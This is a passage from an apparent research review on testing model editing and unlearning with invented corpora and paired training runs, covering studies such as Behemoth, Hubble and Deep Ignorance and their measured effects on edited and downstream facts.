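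Uncertainty adds a further difficulty because it can appear in either a model's probabilities or its text. The model can assign the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80 per cent, or it can assign a probability near 100 per cent to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that changes one may leave the other unchanged.

An invented corpus avoids some of the problems in testing model edits. It fixes the background evidence, and researchers don't have to label entailments by hand. A probability distribution can represent cases with several possible answers, and an explicit weight can represent the strength of the evidence for an edit. Whether models have beliefs remains an open question, but Hase and colleagues treat next-token probabilities as the model's degrees of belief.

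### Calculating what the model should believe

The names and relations in the corpus come from Wikidata, a free database of facts. The corpus has 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects and uses ten relations. Hase and colleagues paired the relations so that one makes certain values of the other more likely. For example, a person's place of education affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. Some pairs, such as sport and time zone, are less natural because relations were paired by how often they occurred together in the database.

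The training text is deliberately noisy. For each subject and relation, a program wrote ten short sentences. At least six of them name the correct object, and the rest may name a different one. The program also wrote sentences that label claims true or false and sentences that join claims with "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter transformer, a scaled-down version of the Mistral 7B design, on about five passes through the resulting 204 million tokens. The model learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

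A second, purely statistical model supplies the right answers. For each subject and relation, it uses a categorical distribution, which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible object. A Dirichlet prior describes what the model assumes about those probabilities before it has any data. With the setting used here, the prior has the same effect as having already counted every object once. If the corpus names object o in n(o) sentences, its probability is

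P(o) = (1 + n(o)) / Σⱼ(1 + n(j))

where the sum runs over all possible objects j.

Suppose there are four possible schools for one person, and they appear in the corpus 8, 1, 1 and 0 times. Adding one to each count gives 9, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 14. The school that never appears therefore has a probability of 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

An edit that names this fourth school counts as new evidence with a chosen weight. A weight of 1,000 acts like 1,000 more sentences and raises the school's probability to 1001/1014, or about 99 per cent. Hase and colleagues define a minimum weight as the smallest that gives the new answer a probability of at least 95 per cent. Here it is 246, since 247/260 is exactly 0.95. All their reported results use the minimum weight.

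The weight needed depends on how many answers are possible. With 100 schools and the same ten sentences, the denominator would start at 110. A weight of 1,000 would then give only about 90 per cent, and the minimum weight would rise to 2,070.

For a downstream fact such as occupation, the statistical model averages over the possible schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

In an invented example, a person has an 80 per cent chance of having attended school A and a 20 per cent chance of having attended school B before the edit. Of A's former students, 70 per cent are architects and 10 per cent are politicians. Of B's, 10 per cent are architects and 60 per cent are politicians. The probability that the person is an architect is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the probability that they are a politician is 0.20. If an edit raises the probability of school B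 to 95 per cent, the probability of architect falls to 0.13 and that of politician rises to about 0.58. The most probable occupation should therefore change from architect to politician, although the edit was only about the school.

### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with rank-1 LoRA, applied to the second matrix of the feed-forward modules, the kind of matrix that ROME changes. Each edit took 40 training steps on the prompt and its new answer. They did not run ROME, but cited work that found this kind of fine-tuning competitive with it.

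The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the language model's answer matched the statistical model's most probable answer, before and after the edit.

| Prompt | All edits | Edits that should change a downstream answer | Edits that correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Same subject, other relation | 93 → 76 | 97 → 1 | 100 → 97 |
| Other subject, same relation | 92 → 91 | 91 → 90 | 83 → 85 |
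| Other subject, other relation | 92 → 92 | 98 → 98 | 93 → 95 |

Efficacy was perfect, and facts about other subjects barely changed. But when an edit should have changed a downstream answer, the model gave the right answer only 1 per cent of the time. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated to San Salvador University. This should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not.

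The correct occupation is different before and after the edit, so a model that ignored the edit's consequences and kept giving the old occupation would show almost the same fall from 97 to 1. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the edit erased the occupation. The probabilities for these downstream facts also moved further from the correct ones, with their average error rising from 0.34 to 0.59.

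How bad the 1 per cent is depends on a choice in the statistical model, whose formula for occupation uses the person's school and the occupations of everyone who went there but gives no special weight to the sentences about that person's own occupation. This is correct in the invented world, where the program drew each of those sentences at random from the occupations typical of the school. The language model could only infer this from the text, and at least six of the ten sentences had named the old occupation. A person who learned that a friend had attended a different university wouldn't usually conclude that the friend had a different job.

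Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model starts with the true dependencies and that other Bayesian models are possible. Only about a fifth of the facts depended on a known fact, which also limited what the language model could learn about the dependencies. Training a language model from scratch on text that contains the new school, but no sentences about the person's occupation, would show whether it had learned to infer the occupation from the school. Without that comparison, the failure could be due to either the editing method or the language model.

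Failures on the logical tests are even harder to attribute to editing. If a model gives "San Salvador University" a high probability after the prompt, it should also give a high probability to the statement that the completed sentence is true. The average gap between these probabilities was already 0.40 before editing and rose to 0.52 afterward. Errors on sentences with "and", "or" and "not" hardly changed, and the model had evidently not learned what those words mean. Hase and colleagues expect that a larger model might do better.

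### Edits to a table of random facts

In Behemoth, every subject, relation and object is a code, so even the names are invented. A program places the codes in sentences with a fixed grammar. Subjects, relations and objects each have their own set of tokens, so a token used in subjects never appears in an object. In English, by contrast, "Washington" can be a person or a place.

In the main dataset, 120,000 subjects each have six relations, and the program picks the object for each relation at random from 400 possibilities, making 720,000 independent facts. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a model with the 31-million-parameter Pythia architecture on these facts from scratch. After 460 passes through the data, it got 95.4 per cent of them right. They had chosen the number of subjects so that the facts would use nearly all of the model's capacity, leaving little for an edit to use.

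The experiments tested four changes. The first gave a single fact a new object. The second gave the same new object to ten facts that shared a relation and an object. The third gave a different new object to each of ten facts that had different objects. The fourth was meant to make the model forget a relation by giving all 120,000 subjects the same object for it. This differs from most unlearning because the model learns a specific wrong answer.

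For the smaller edits, Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned on repeated copies of the new facts mixed with unchanged facts, some of which shared the edited object. They found this mixture essential for preserving the model's other knowledge. To make the model forget a relation, they trained it on 5 per cent of that relation's facts, mixed with an equal amount of text about other relations. They tuned the learning rate and length of training separately for each experiment, so the scores are close to the best each method could reach.

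A LoRA update of rank 32 was enough for one edit or ten identical edits, and accuracy on other facts stayed high. Ten different edits needed a rank of at least 64, and higher ranks reduced accuracy on other facts more. This fits the idea that rank limits how many separate changes an update can make, although ten edits needed a rank far above ten. ROME, tested only on single edits, failed about 5 per cent of the time.

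Forgetting a relation generalised from the 5 per cent sample to nearly all the other subjects, but accuracy on the remaining facts fell to between 70 and 80 per cent, depending on the rank. Rank 128 and full fine-tuning gave the best results. The damage surprised Iofinova and Alistarh because a much smaller change should have been enough: the model could have kept all its stored facts and learned to output one fixed object whenever the prompt contained that relation.

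### Facts that depend on each other

In the main dataset, no fact implies any other, so it can't test downstream facts. Two further datasets can.

One experiment made the first two relations perfectly correlated. Each had only two possible objects, and a subject's value for one relation always matched its value for the other. With 170,000 subjects, the model reached 98 per cent accuracy. Single ROME edits to the first relation always succeeded, but the second relation changed to match in only 90 per cent of cases. The other methods also sometimes changed one relation without the other.

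The changes to the two relations differed more when Iofinova and Alistarh tried to make the model forget the first one. The higher the rank of the update, the less the second relation changed, and with full fine-tuning it hardly changed at all. Anyone could then recover the supposedly forgotten answer by asking for the second relation. Full fine-tuning would have passed a test that checked only the first relation.

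The other dataset has nested facts. For example, Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield and Mary lives in Springfield. The training text includes all three kinds of statement. If an edit moves Mary to a company in another town, her home should change too. Edits to people's employers succeeded about as often as in the main dataset, but the success rate for their homes was practically zero with every method.

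The model had probably never linked the three facts, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence against the editing methods. If it had worked out each person's home from their employer, the extra statements would have taken up almost no space, because storing every company's location needs only about 40,000 bits. Instead, the number of subjects the model could hold fell from 120,000 to about 80,000.

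A rough count supports the same conclusion. Naming one of 400 objects takes about 8.6 bits, and naming one of 40 towns takes about 5.3. The answers in the main dataset amount to about 6.2 million bits, and those in the nested dataset amount to about 6.7 million if the model memorised each person's home separately. The two totals are similar, as they would be if the model had stored "Mary lives in Springfield" as a separate fact. Training on a larger nested dataset for five times as long did not fix this. If the model stored Mary's home separately, editing her employer could not change it.

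### Which layers to edit

Iofinova and Alistarh also fine-tuned every combination of the model's six layers, changing only the attention modules, only the feed-forward modules or both. For either one or ten edits, changing a single module in one well-chosen layer was enough to insert the new facts and preserve the others. Any combination of two or more layers could make the edits.

The best choice of layers to train depended on the number of edits. Training more layers was associated with lower accuracy on other facts after a single edit, but mostly with higher accuracy after ten. With ten edits, training the last layer and the feed-forward module of the first layer helped most. The fine-tuning data differed only in the number of edits, since the ten-edit set was ten single-edit sets joined and shuffled.

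Results also depended on the editing method. ROME depended on editing the first layer, while fine-tuning worked in many places. With LoRA, changing only attention modules usually preserved more of the other facts, but forgetting a whole relation worked best when the update included the feed-forward modules. In the correlated dataset, training the first layer's attention module or the last layer's feed-forward module made the second relation less likely to follow the first. Two researchers using the same method on different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about downstream facts.

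ROME's designers chose layers by restoring internal states to see which ones recovered a fact. Iofinova and Alistarh tested whether a version of that procedure, activation patching, could predict the best layers. They ran the model on one prompt, then on another with a different answer, and copied one internal state from the first run into the second. The score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied state restores:

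M = (d_restored − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

Here d is the model's raw score for the first prompt's answer minus its raw score for the second prompt's answer. If d is 6 in the first run, −4 in the second and 1 after the copy, then M is 0.5.

Patching gave high scores to the first layer at the subject tokens, which was also the best place for ROME edits. It was a poor guide for fine-tuning, where the last layer was often the best choice. A state can therefore be important for producing an answer even when a different layer is a safer place to change that answer. The scores were also nearly identical for all six relations, so patching could not locate one relation separately from another.

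The size of the change made by full fine-tuning was no better a guide to choosing a LoRA rank. For a single edit, fewer than 40 of 256 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the change in each matrix. Larger edits spread over many more directions, but when Iofinova and Alistarh restricted training to a few layers, the number of directions sometimes fell by a factor of ten. The edits still worked, so many different weight changes can evidently produce the same edit.

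### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, it was easy to change the chosen answer and hard to change the facts that depended on it. Small edits also did little harm to facts about other subjects. The studies differ in too many ways to compare their scores.

| | Hase and colleagues | Iofinova and Alistarh |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 83 million | 31 million |
| Facts | 100,000, with some conflicting statements | 720,000 in the main dataset, with no conflicts |
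| Passes through the corpus | 5 | 460 |
| Editing methods | LoRA at rank 1 | ROME, LoRA at ranks 32 to 128, full fine-tuning |
| Unchanged facts in the fine-tuning data | No | Yes |
| Link to the downstream fact | Probable | Certain |
| Correct answer | Taken from the statistical model | Fixed by the table |

The two studies reported very different downstream scores, 1 per cent for rank-1 LoRA on the Wikidata corpus and 90 per cent for ROME on the correlated dataset. ROME may be better at updating downstream facts than rank-1 LoRA, but the tasks were also very different. In the correlated dataset, the downstream fact had only two possible values and matched the edited fact for all 170,000 subjects. In the Wikidata corpus, a person's school only made some occupations more likely, and the text had directly stated the old occupation several times. Running both sets of methods on both corpora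 would show how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from the tasks.

It is also unclear from these studies how LoRA's rank affects downstream facts. Behemoth's forgetting experiment suggests that changes carry over to related facts more often at lower ranks. Hase and colleagues saw almost no carry-over at the lowest possible rank, but they tested no other rank and edited only one fact at a time.

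### Representation shattering

Neither study explains why an edit sometimes damages facts it was not meant to change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that related facts share a geometric arrangement inside the model and that an edit can distort the whole arrangement.

The invented world has 2,048 entities. Each of three rings holds all of them, arranged like the numbers on a clock, in a different random order. Each relation is a relative position on one ring, such as "two steps clockwise in the first order". Relations go up to four steps in either direction, which makes 24 in total. The facts on one ring constrain each other tightly. If an edit changes which entity comes right after position 5, the entity two steps after position 4 should change as well.

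Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. It learned 94 to 99 per cent of them, depending on the ring. It was about as accurate on reverse facts withheld from training, and it answered most questions that combined two relations. When they plotted the model's internal vectors for the entities, the points formed a ring in the right order. Unlike Behemoth's nested model, this one had learned how its facts were related.

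To measure distortion, they recorded the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities, before and after an edit. If D₀ is the table of distances before and D₁ the table after, the measure is

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. R is zero if no distance changes. Across edited models, it was closely associated with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905).

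They then varied how far each edit moved an answer along the ring. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts from a ring that the editing method neither edited nor tried to protect. AlphaEdit and PMET are later methods in the same family as ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | Correcting a mistake | False answer 1 step away | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −77.9 |
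| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −52.7 |

The newer methods did less damage, but all did some. Moving an answer by one step did almost no harm, but moving it by two lowered accuracy by more than 40 points with every method. For ROME edits to the ring itself, R rose from 1.8 at one step to 21.9 at two and 27.9 at four. Even using ROME to correct a genuine mistake lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

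Nishi and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence, but not proof, that the distortion causes the damage. The experiment varied the distance of the edit, and a more distant answer may also require a larger change to the weights. That change could both distort the vectors and ruin the answers, without the distortion causing the damage. Comparing edits that change the weights equally but differ in distance would help to distinguish these explanations.

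The model is also extremely narrow, with internal vectors of 24 numbers, and it has to store about 49,000 facts. ROME limits the side effects of an edit by avoiding directions that many stored facts use, and few directions are free in such a small space. Iofinova and Alistarh, whose model is about ten times as wide, report no comparable collapse after single ROME edits. Their facts were also independent of each other, so either the greater width or the independence could explain the difference in results.

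Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in pretrained models. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Before editing, the model's vectors for the months formed a ring. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model scored on a general reasoning test. The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers changed the country of each of 25 cities, once to the country nearest in the model's internal space and once to the furthest. The far edits caused about 15 per cent more distortion on average, a much weaker effect than in the invented world.

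Later work has built on the idea more than tested it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses roughly stable internal directions as a working assumption about when editing is safe. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes an editing method designed to preserve the overall arrangement while moving only a small part of it.

### Why an edit may fail to spread

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, studies the problem found with Behemoth's nested facts. The experiment uses an invented network of facts in which reaching an answer takes two steps, such as from a person to an employer to a town. Niu edits the first step, which should also change the two-step answer.

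Niu compared four small models. One was an ordinary transformer, and another ran the same layers several times. The other two added a shared memory, a separate set of weights that the model reads at several points while processing a question. Each fact has an identifiable place in the memory, so an edit can change it there and every later reading uses the new version.

Niu counted only two-step questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had succeeded on the first step. The figures are ranges across five training runs.

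| Model | Share of two-step answers that changed correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.00–0.03 |
| Repeated layers | 0.04–0.30 |
| Ordinary transformer with shared memory | 0.71–0.96 |
| Repeated layers with shared memory | 0.78–0.92 |

The near-zero result for the ordinary transformer matches Behemoth's. It probably has the same cause, because this model scored near chance on new two-step combinations, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to familiar ones. The model with repeated layers could answer new combinations, but most edits still did not spread. Learning to combine facts was therefore not enough for an edit to spread, because the edit also had to reach a version of the fact that the model used again in the second step.

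The memory made edits less specific. In the model with repeated layers and memory, a typical edit changed 0.1 to 1.5 per cent of unrelated answers, but facts stored in the same part of the memory as the edited one changed 5 to 50 per cent of the time. Niu does not claim that the results extend to models trained on natural language.

### Whether invented tables are too unlike language

The main objection to this work is that a table of codes lacks the features of language that make facts usable. Ordinary text repeats a fact in many wordings and alongside related facts, whereas Behemoth's model was trained on each fact in a fixed form, in shuffled order. Iofinova and Alistarh themselves cite earlier work with invented biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that models needed varied training text before they could use stored facts to answer questions. If that also holds for editing, downstream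 facts may fail to change because of how the model learned them, and a method that fails on a table could work on a model trained on ordinary text.

Iofinova and Alistarh reply that much of what people want from model editing involves factual data similar to their triples. They accept that their grammar leaves out important features of language, and say they gave up realism for precise measurement. With natural text, nobody knows the full set of answers that an edit should leave alone, so measurements of damage depend on samples and substitutes. This is a good defence of using Behemoth to compare side effects, but it doesn't answer the worry about downstream facts, because we can't infer from precise measurements how a differently trained model would behave.

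Nishi and colleagues argue that if an editing method fails in a simple and systematic setting, nobody should readily trust it at scale. That would follow if the simple setting were easier in every respect. But a model that is 24 numbers wide or filled to capacity may be harder to edit than a large one, and an edit has no way to spread in a model that memorised "Mary lives in Springfield" as a separate fact. Hase and colleagues, who claim less, present the corpus mainly as a demonstration of how to score edits exactly, and say that a larger model might pass.

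Part of what the small models showed also holds in pretrained models, where edited facts failed to spread to two-step questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that after editing, three such models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time and knew 86 to 91 per cent of the facts needed for the second step. A general inability to combine facts can't fully explain the failure in these models, because before editing they could combine two known facts about half of the time without writing out their reasoning.

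Researchers disagree about whether better methods can fix this. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the problem is built into editing, because a search for the smallest change that produces a given output can find a shortcut unrelated to meaning, much as an adversarial attack does. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* gives evidence that this is not true of all editing. Its method, LEGIBLE, trains the new fact using phrases and targets that the edited model itself produces, with no two-step questions in the training data. After this training, on 213 questions from the MQuAKE test set, the models combined the new facts with others more often than they combined facts they already knew.

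## Paired models trained with and without the target text

Training paired models keeps some of the control that an invented corpus gives, but allows larger models and ordinary text. Researchers train two models on the same web corpus and add the target text to only one model's training data. They can then try to remove the text from that model and compare the result with the model trained without it.

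### What to measure removal against

Suppose a model has trained on a biography of Dora Sloan, an invented American diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. An engineer uses unlearning to remove the biography and then asks the model for her nationality. Successful unlearning need not bring accuracy on such questions down to zero, or even to random guessing, because a model that never trained on the biography could still guess that she is American. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, wrote biographies like this one and found that models trained without them could sometimes give the right nationality from the name alone.

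The model without the text, or clean model, therefore sets the target. If s is the score on questions about the text, the share of the gap that a method closes is

G = (s_before − s_after) / (s_before − s_clean)

In a hypothetical example, the original model answers 100 per cent of the questions correctly and the clean model answers 30 per cent. A method that lowers the original model's score to 65 per cent closes half the gap (G = 0.5), and one that lowers it to 30 per cent closes the whole gap (G = 1). A score of 10 per cent would give G = 1.29. The model would then do worse than one that never trained on the text, probably because it had learned to avoid the right answers.

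A clean model, trained without the target text, is a standard only for judging removal. To judge an edit that replaces a fact, a researcher would also want a model trained on the new fact from the start. Even when an edited model's answers match the clean model's, its weights may still hold the information, so some of the studies below train the models further and check whether it comes back.

### Altered pronouns in Pythia

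An early version of this comparison replaced text instead of removing it. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues returned four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They restored the optimiser state and repeated the last 7 per cent of training on the same batches, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21 per cent.

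Every retrained model made fewer stereotyped choices on WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations with the expected pronouns. The largest went from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite one. Biderman and colleagues kept the data order fixed because earlier work suggested that order alone can affect this kind of bias. If they had compared models trained on two unrelated datasets, they couldn't have attributed the change to the pronouns.

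The retrained models had completed 93 or 79 per cent of the original training before the change, so they don't show what a model would be like if it had never trained on the original pronouns. Pronoun use is also a pattern across millions of documents, while most corrections concern a fact that appears in far fewer.

### Hubble's eight core models

Hubble, released in October 2025, has pairs of models whose training data differs from the start. The "standard" models trained on DCLM, an English web corpus, and the "perturbed" models trained on the same corpus with extra text inserted. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two corpus lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens), with and without the inserted text. Wei and colleagues also trained several smaller groups of perturbed models.

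| Group | Models | Training tokens | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Four 1B, four 8B | 100 or 500 billion | Size, corpus length, inserted text |
| Interference | Three 1B | 100 billion | Which kind of text is inserted |
| Timing | Six 1B | 100 billion | When the inserted text appears |
| Paraphrase | One 1B, one 8B | 100 billion | Some insertions reworded instead of copied exactly |
| Architecture | Two 1B | 100 billion | Number of layers |

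The inserted text covers three risks of memorisation. The copyright texts are passages from books and Wikipedia, and sentences each paired with a held-out paraphrase. The privacy texts are invented biographies, court records and chats. The third risk is that training on test material can inflate a model's score, so the inserted text also includes questions and answers from standard tests.

A program inserts each passage into a gap between two documents in a training sequence, then trims the sequence back to 2,048 tokens. The rest of the batch stays the same. The inserted copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the shorter corpus and 0.016 per cent of the longer one. The standard and perturbed versions of the 1-billion-parameter model score about the same on the general tests that Wei and colleagues report for both.

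Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although smaller datasets used only some of these levels. This avoids the main weakness of comparing real facts by frequency, because any other difference between a biography with 256 copies and one with a single copy is due to chance. To keep the counts accurate, they also removed from the web corpus 7,540 documents that contained text matching the insertions. Where a short test question already appeared in the corpus, they dropped the question instead.

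Comparing inserted biographies with similar ones that the model never trained on can show the effect of the copies. The measure is how often the inserted biography is more predictable to the model when one of each is picked at random. Without any memorisation, this would happen about half the time. For the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens, the proportion was 0.54 with one copy, 0.65 with four, 0.90 with sixteen and 1.00 with 64. For the standard model, which trained on none of the biographies, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 for every group, as expected if the assignment was random.

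By this measure, a single copy leaves little for an unlearning method to remove. But in models trained on the shorter corpus, one copy raised accuracy on three of the inserted test sets.

Models trained on the longer corpus memorised text less strongly from the same number of copies, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. The longer run puts more text between copies and makes each copy a smaller share of the whole, and comparing the core models doesn't separate these two effects. The larger models memorised text with fewer copies than the smaller ones.

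How much a model appears to know also depends on the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the shorter corpus was nearly always right about biographies with 16 copies when the prompt included most of the person's other details. It was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the name. Each biography ended with a long identification code, which the models could often complete from the full preceding text but couldn't produce from the name alone. They would therefore pass a removal test that prompted for the code using only the name, even before any unlearning.

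The 8-billion-parameter paraphrase model was trained on a different wording of the biography each time. At high copy counts, it answered name-only questions more accurately than the model trained on exact copies, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about varied training text. It was less accurate (89 per cent against 100) on the easiest questions, where the prompt gave every other detail.

### Whether the insertions affect each other

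Each perturbed model combines thousands of small experiments in one training run, so one insertion could affect the results for another. To check for this, Wei and colleagues trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with insertions for only one of the three risks. Each model matched the core model, which had trained on all three, on text for its own risk. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) also ran ten experiments while training one 1.5-billion-parameter model and reproduced several earlier results on memorisation and contaminated tests, which suggests that experiments can share a training run.

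The Hubble check compares averages across whole kinds of text, so it can't rule out that one biography affects another. Similar insertions do seem to affect each other. For example, many items in ELLie, a small language test, begin with the same sentence, and the random draw gave some of them 16 copies and others none. The perturbed models correctly answered more than half of the items with no copies, while the standard models correctly answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was no use for studying dilution.

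The biographies show a milder version of the problem. The perturbed models assigned higher probability than the standard models even to biographies with no copies in the training data, because they had learned the template from the other biographies. This affects what counts as a clean model in the unlearning test.

### When the text appears

The six timing models had the same insertions, but only during one half or one quarter of training. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them on Wei and colleagues' tests. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than the core model, whose insertions were spread across the whole run. Checkpoints from the four models with insertions in only one quarter explain this difference by showing that memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

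This seems to conflict with Biderman and colleagues' finding that the sequences Pythia had memorised were spread almost evenly across training. But that analysis used the text in its original order, and related text could appear again later, whereas the Hubble runs stop all exposure to a text at a known point. The Pythia result also came from a 12-billion-parameter model, while the timing runs used 1 billion parameters.

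The timing runs suggest ordinary training on unrelated text as a baseline for unlearning, since it makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier. An unlearning method should beat the same amount of ordinary training, especially when it also trains on a retain set. The runs don't show whether any trace of the early text remained in the weights or whether the model would relearn it faster than a standard model.

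### Hubble's unlearning test

Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the model's internal vectors for the forget set towards a random direction and is designed to keep those for the retain set unchanged. RR (Representation Rerouting) uses LoRA to make the forget-set vectors perpendicular to their original direction. SatImp instead lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget-set text, weighting some tokens more than others.

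Wei and colleagues ran the test once with passages from little-read books and once with the invented biographies. They scored passages by the average log-probability of the text. For biographies, the model had to pick the right detail from a list of candidates after reading the preceding text. They divided each dataset into three sets, using only passages or biographies that appeared in the training data either 256 times or not at all.

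| Set | Copies in training | Score wanted after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | 256 | That of the standard model |
| Keep | 256 | That of the perturbed model before unlearning |
| Unseen | 0 | That of the perturbed model before unlearning |

The Unlearn and Keep sets are two halves of the same group. Their biographies follow one template, describe the same kind of invented person and appeared the same number of times. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that frequency distorts unlearning scores, but it can't explain a difference between these two sets.

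No method reached the target. All three lowered the score on the Unlearn set, but they also lowered it on the Keep and Unseen sets, so the whole model moved towards the standard one. SatImp came closest, but the methods can be compared only roughly because they were tuned unevenly. The published settings allow 54 combinations for RMU and 8 for RR.

Part of the reason may be the retain set, which in the main test was general Wikipedia text. It contains none of the inserted biographies, so a method could do well on both parts of the training objective by making every biography less probable. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Keep set as the retain set, so that training directly penalised damage to it. The pattern stayed the same, and RMU and RR did worse, so the choice of retain set can't be the full explanation.

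Another possible reason is that the model represents all the biographies in much the same way. RMU and RR change internal vectors, and two biographies written from one template may produce very similar vectors until the model reaches the details that distinguish them. Wei and colleagues did not test this, but they conclude that current methods erase knowledge of a whole distribution of text instead of the selected examples.

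Because these methods damage the Keep set, a company that used one to delete Dora Sloan's record would also degrade its model's memory of other people. Common tests would miss this failure of specificity. The standard and perturbed models have similar general abilities, so a method could turn one into the other without lowering its general scores. Only a test on closely related text that the model should keep would reveal the loss.

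The standard model is only an approximate reference for the Unlearn set, because it was trained on none of the biographies. An exact comparison would use a model trained on all of them except that set. Such a model would have learned the template, so it would probably assign somewhat higher probability to the missing biographies. The perturbed model's score on the Unseen set is a good estimate of this, because the biographies with no copies were chosen at random. Using that score would make the target for the Unlearn set slightly easier to reach, but the damage to the Keep set would still be a problem.

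The test also used the most heavily repeated text in the suite, a group of biographies with 256 copies each. Removing one of these biographies is probably much harder than removing a fact the model has barely learned, so the results may be close to a worst case.

### Leaving a topic out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without an entire subject. They wanted to know whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data would protect open-weight models, which anyone can modify, better than suppressing it after training. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used published biology related to biological threats.

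The models each had 6.9 billion parameters and Pythia's architecture, and trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. One model trained on all the text. For the others, a program searched for documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The "strong" filter removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the web text and 9 per cent of the final-stage text. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text, but in the final stage it passed these documents to a small classifier and removed only about 5 per cent of the text. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

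The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 25 on either biology test.

| Training text | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models were close to chance when they scored each answer without seeing the others, but well above chance when they could see all four options. Skill at multiple-choice tests probably explains some of that above-chance performance. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent on the original set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but this may not have removed all such clues. If an unlearned model scored 35 per cent on this test, someone without the filtered model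 for comparison could easily mistake that for leftover knowledge.

These pairs are less exact than Hubble's. A keyword filter misses some relevant text and removes a lot of harmless biology, and the filtered models trained on extra text to replace what was removed. Small differences in general ability are also hard to interpret. The weak filter raised the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 47 to 54 per cent, and it isn't obvious why removing biology would do that.

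O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which reroutes internal vectors as RR does. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training, both alone and with an added procedure meant to make it more robust. Before any further training, the two approaches seemed about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on questions that listed the answer options, and filtering did slightly better on questions that didn't.

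The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. The filtered models resisted relearning the biology for more than ten times as long as models treated with earlier post-training methods. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered model's biology scores. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had mostly hidden the knowledge, since unrelated text could hardly have taught it again.

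O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models could find the answer there, but the models with circuit breaking often couldn't. This is an advantage in a safeguard, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. But it goes too far for knowledge correction, because a model that merely lacks a fact should still be able to read it in the prompt. It would also interfere with in-context editing on the same subject.

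O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace the removed facts with false ones, but this didn't work. They used a language model to write two inaccurate versions of the biology papers, one with errors meant to escape a non-expert and one with radically altered text. They added these papers to the final stage of training. This was no better than filtering alone, and training on the papers often raised the biology scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better, and that rewriting each paper separately didn't produce a consistent set of false claims. By contrast, synthetic document fine-tuning usually starts from one detailed description of the false world.

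Filtering training data may more easily produce a model that lacks a particular fact than one that lacks a broad habit. In Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing examples of traits such as bold formatting or presenting both sides of an issue from OLMo's fine-tuning data barely changed most of those traits in the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, whereas a model can pick up general tendencies from almost any of it.

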